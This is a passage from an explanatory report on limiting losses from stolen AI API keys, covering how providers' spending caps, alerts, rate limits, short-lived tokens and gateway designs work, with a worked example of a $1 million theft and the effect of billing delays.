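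For example, suppose a caller has $10 left and requests several code reviews, each with 200,000 text tokens of input and a maximum reply of 64,000. For each call, the server reserves $1 for the input and $1.60 for the maximum reply, or $2.60 in total. It accepts three calls and refuses a fourth, because four would need $10.40. If each of the three replies is only 4,000 tokens long, each call costs $1.10, and the caller has $6.70 left for more calls.

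The drawback is that the server refused the fourth call even though the balance would have covered it. Developers can reduce the problem by setting a realistic maximum length. The server must also check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous calls against the same last $3.

To apply its limit on input text tokens, Anthropic estimates the count at the start of a request and corrects it as the request runs. It counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum reply length doesn't use up any of the limit in advance. This is reasonable for managing capacity from minute to minute, but it doesn't cap the bill.

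Anthropic's gateway for companies that use its coding tools also doesn't reserve money for a call in advance. It lets the call through if the developer's spending is below the cap, then adds the cost afterwards. Anthropic describes the cap as a circuit breaker, not an invoice. Calls that start before the cap is reached can still push spending over it, by about *kc* if *k* calls are in progress at an average cost of *c*.

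If this gateway can't reach its spending records within two seconds, it lets the request through by default, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. Administrators can set it to refuse requests instead. A group's spending cap applies to each member separately, so a $100 daily cap on a group of 200 developers allows them to spend a total of $20,000 a day.

### Caps and alerts at the main providers

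OpenAI's monthly spending limits have not always blocked further requests. In *OpenAI* (2024), Willison welcomed a monthly limit for each project that would reject any requests above it. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of a monthly budget that sent alerts but let requests continue. Someone who remembered the earlier version could easily have assumed that the budget would also block requests.

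OpenAI's *Spend limits* now clearly separates the two, but entering an amount doesn't create a cap unless the customer also switches on "hard" enforcement. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a monthly workspace cap that also rejects requests.

Google automatically caps how much new paying Gemini customers can spend. According to Google, the billing cap is $250 at the first paid level, $2,000 at the second, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000 at the third. An automatic cap protects people who never look at the settings, including small developers like the one who reported an $82,000 bill in two days.

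Customers can also set their own spending caps. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap covers a single service in a single project for a calendar month. An intruder with broad permissions in a cloud account could therefore move to a project without a cap. The intruder could also raise the cap, so companies should not give the accounts that run their programs permission to change caps.

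### A $10,000 cap against a $1 million theft

Google has reported a theft with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and losses of up to $1 million at some other organisations. Suppose one theft combined the two, with $1 million spent over 500,000 calls in exactly eight hours:

- $1,000,000 / 500,000 = $2 a call
- 500,000 / (8 × 3,600) = about 17 calls a second, or 1,040 a minute
- $1,000,000 / 8 = $125,000 an hour, or about $2,083 a minute

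This rate is about 21 times the $100 a minute calculated above for one model at Anthropic's highest standard level, so the thief would need access to many models or accounts, or to the account of a customer with individually negotiated limits.

A daily cap of $10,000 that took effect immediately would stop the theft after $10,000 / $2,083 per minute = 4.8 minutes, or about 5,000 calls. The victim would lose 1% of the original amount.

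Real spending caps take effect after a delay, because the provider has to collect usage records from many servers and calculate their cost. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for project caps, with customers charged for anything spent in the meantime. If the cap is *B*, the thief spends *v* per minute and the delay is *d* minutes, the loss is about *B* + *vd*, or the amount the thief would have spent without a cap if that is less.

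| Delay in spending data | When service stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 minutes | $10,000 |
| 10 minutes | 14.8 minutes | About $31,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | $135,000 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours 5 minutes | $510,000 |
| 24 hours | After the theft has ended | $1,000,000 |

With a ten-minute delay, the victim loses three times the cap. Lowering the cap to $1,000 would help little, because about $21,000 of the loss comes from the delay. Slowing the thief down would help more. If limits on text tokens held spending to $100 a minute, the same delay would add only $1,000, so the cap and the token limits work best together.

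Long calls have the same effect as a delay when the service doesn't reserve money in advance. If each call lasts a minute, about 1,040 are in progress when the cap takes effect, and they add another $2,083 to the bill. Google Cloud lets calls in progress finish and charges for them.

The last row of the table is realistic for a company that relies on its ordinary bill. Google Cloud says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. It bases most caps on estimates at list prices so that it can act sooner. In PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, a developer reported deleting all their keys and then seeing charges rise by $200 in 20 minutes. Delayed records may also explain this complaint, since some of those charges could have been for earlier calls.

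The example also assumes a daily cap, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral describe monthly ones. A company that expects to spend $10,000 a day might set a monthly cap of $300,000. At the start of a month, the thief could spend all of it in 2.4 hours. Anthropic's gateway offers daily caps, but a thief who steals the provider's key can bypass the gateway. Until providers offer daily caps, a company would reduce the loss from any one stolen key by dividing its work among several projects, each with a smaller monthly cap.

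### When a cap stops honest customers

A thief who uses up a company's monthly cap also shuts down the company's own service. If this happens on the third of the month, the company has to raise the cap or wait weeks for it to reset. A competitor or vandal could cause such an outage deliberately, using a stolen key or just the company's public chat page.

A hospital or an emergency line might prefer a high spending cap, a strict rate limit and someone on call to respond to alerts, because losing the service could be worse than a large bill. Most businesses can use separate caps instead. If the public chat page has its own project and cap, a visitor who uses up that budget can't stop the company's internal programs.

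Alerts give little warning when a thief spends as fast as the one in the example. Google Cloud sends them at 50%, 80% and 100% of a cap. With a $10,000 cap and no delay, the thief would go from 50% to 100% in 2.4 minutes, hardly enough time for an employee to read the message and find the right key. For a program that goes slightly over budget each month, the same alerts could arrive days before it reaches the cap.

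Restoring service can also be risky. After a customer manually lifts one of Google's caps, the cap won't stop service again that month unless the customer also raises its amount. Someone who only lifts the cap, without first revoking the stolen key, lets the thief keep using the service without a cap for the rest of the month.

Caps can also fail by stopping service too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini had rejected requests for about 15 hours while the account page showed ¥9,089 of spending against a cap of ¥20,000. This is one customer's report and the cause is unknown, but it shows why a business that depends on a model should test how its program handles rejected requests.

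### When the attacker controls the machine

Short-lived access tokens give much less protection against an intruder who has taken over the machine that uses them. The intruder can read the current token and, when it expires, request another as the legitimate program does. Address restrictions don't help, because the requests come from an approved address. An intruder who can use the machine's private key can also pass the certificate check.

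Federation still makes it harder to build a resale business on such a theft. A reseller can copy an ordinary key into a pool and use it for months. With federation, the reseller has to keep control of the victim's machine or return often for new access tokens. Once the owner removes the intruder, any copied access token expires, by default within an hour. In the example, though, an hour's use would cost $125,000, so even a short-lived access token needs a usage cap.

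If a thief exchanges a program's signed statement before the program does, the program's attempt fails, and Anthropic records the reuse in the customer's login history. Restarting a program can cause the same error, so a recorded reuse is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a break-in.

### Keeping a gateway from becoming the main target

A caller may be able to misuse the provider keys a gateway holds without breaking into the gateway. In a "confused deputy" attack, the caller tricks a trusted program into using somebody else's credential. Chandramouli and Butcher consider this one of the biggest risks in any system that exchanges credentials on behalf of several callers.

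They suggest splitting the gateway, ideally giving each application its own, with a single credential. A company with twelve applications would then run twelve small gateways. Someone who broke into the marketing chatbot's gateway could spend that chatbot's budget but couldn't reach the keys for the other eleven applications.

The company would also have twelve gateways to update, and a flaw in the software would affect all of them. Automated deployment makes this manageable for a large company. A small team might do better with one gateway on a private network, separate provider credentials for each application and a cap on each. Where the provider supports federation, the gateway can use short-lived access tokens instead of permanent keys. A malicious release such as LiteLLM 1.107.0 could then collect no long-lived provider keys from the gateway, although it could still use the gateway's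 access while it was running.

### Whether the controls reduce losses

Chandramouli and Butcher, like the providers' manuals, explain how these controls work but don't report how much money the controls have saved. No figures here show that companies that use workload identity or address restrictions lose less to theft than similar companies that don't.

Spend caps need less evidence than the other controls because a working cap directly limits the bill. The unknowns are how many customers switch one on, how high they set it, and how often it blocks legitimate use. *Your Gemini API services paused due to spend caps*, a forum post by Alex, describes a possible success, in which Google told Alex that a cap had paused a project Alex had not used for some time. A thief might have been using the key, or Alex might have left a program running, but in either case the cap stopped the spending before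 Alex noticed it.

Google could measure how much spending caps reduce losses from leaked keys by comparing the bills from those leaks before and after its automatic caps began, among customers with similar payment histories. Comparing accounts with and without optional caps would be misleading, because customers who choose to set caps are probably more careful in other ways too.
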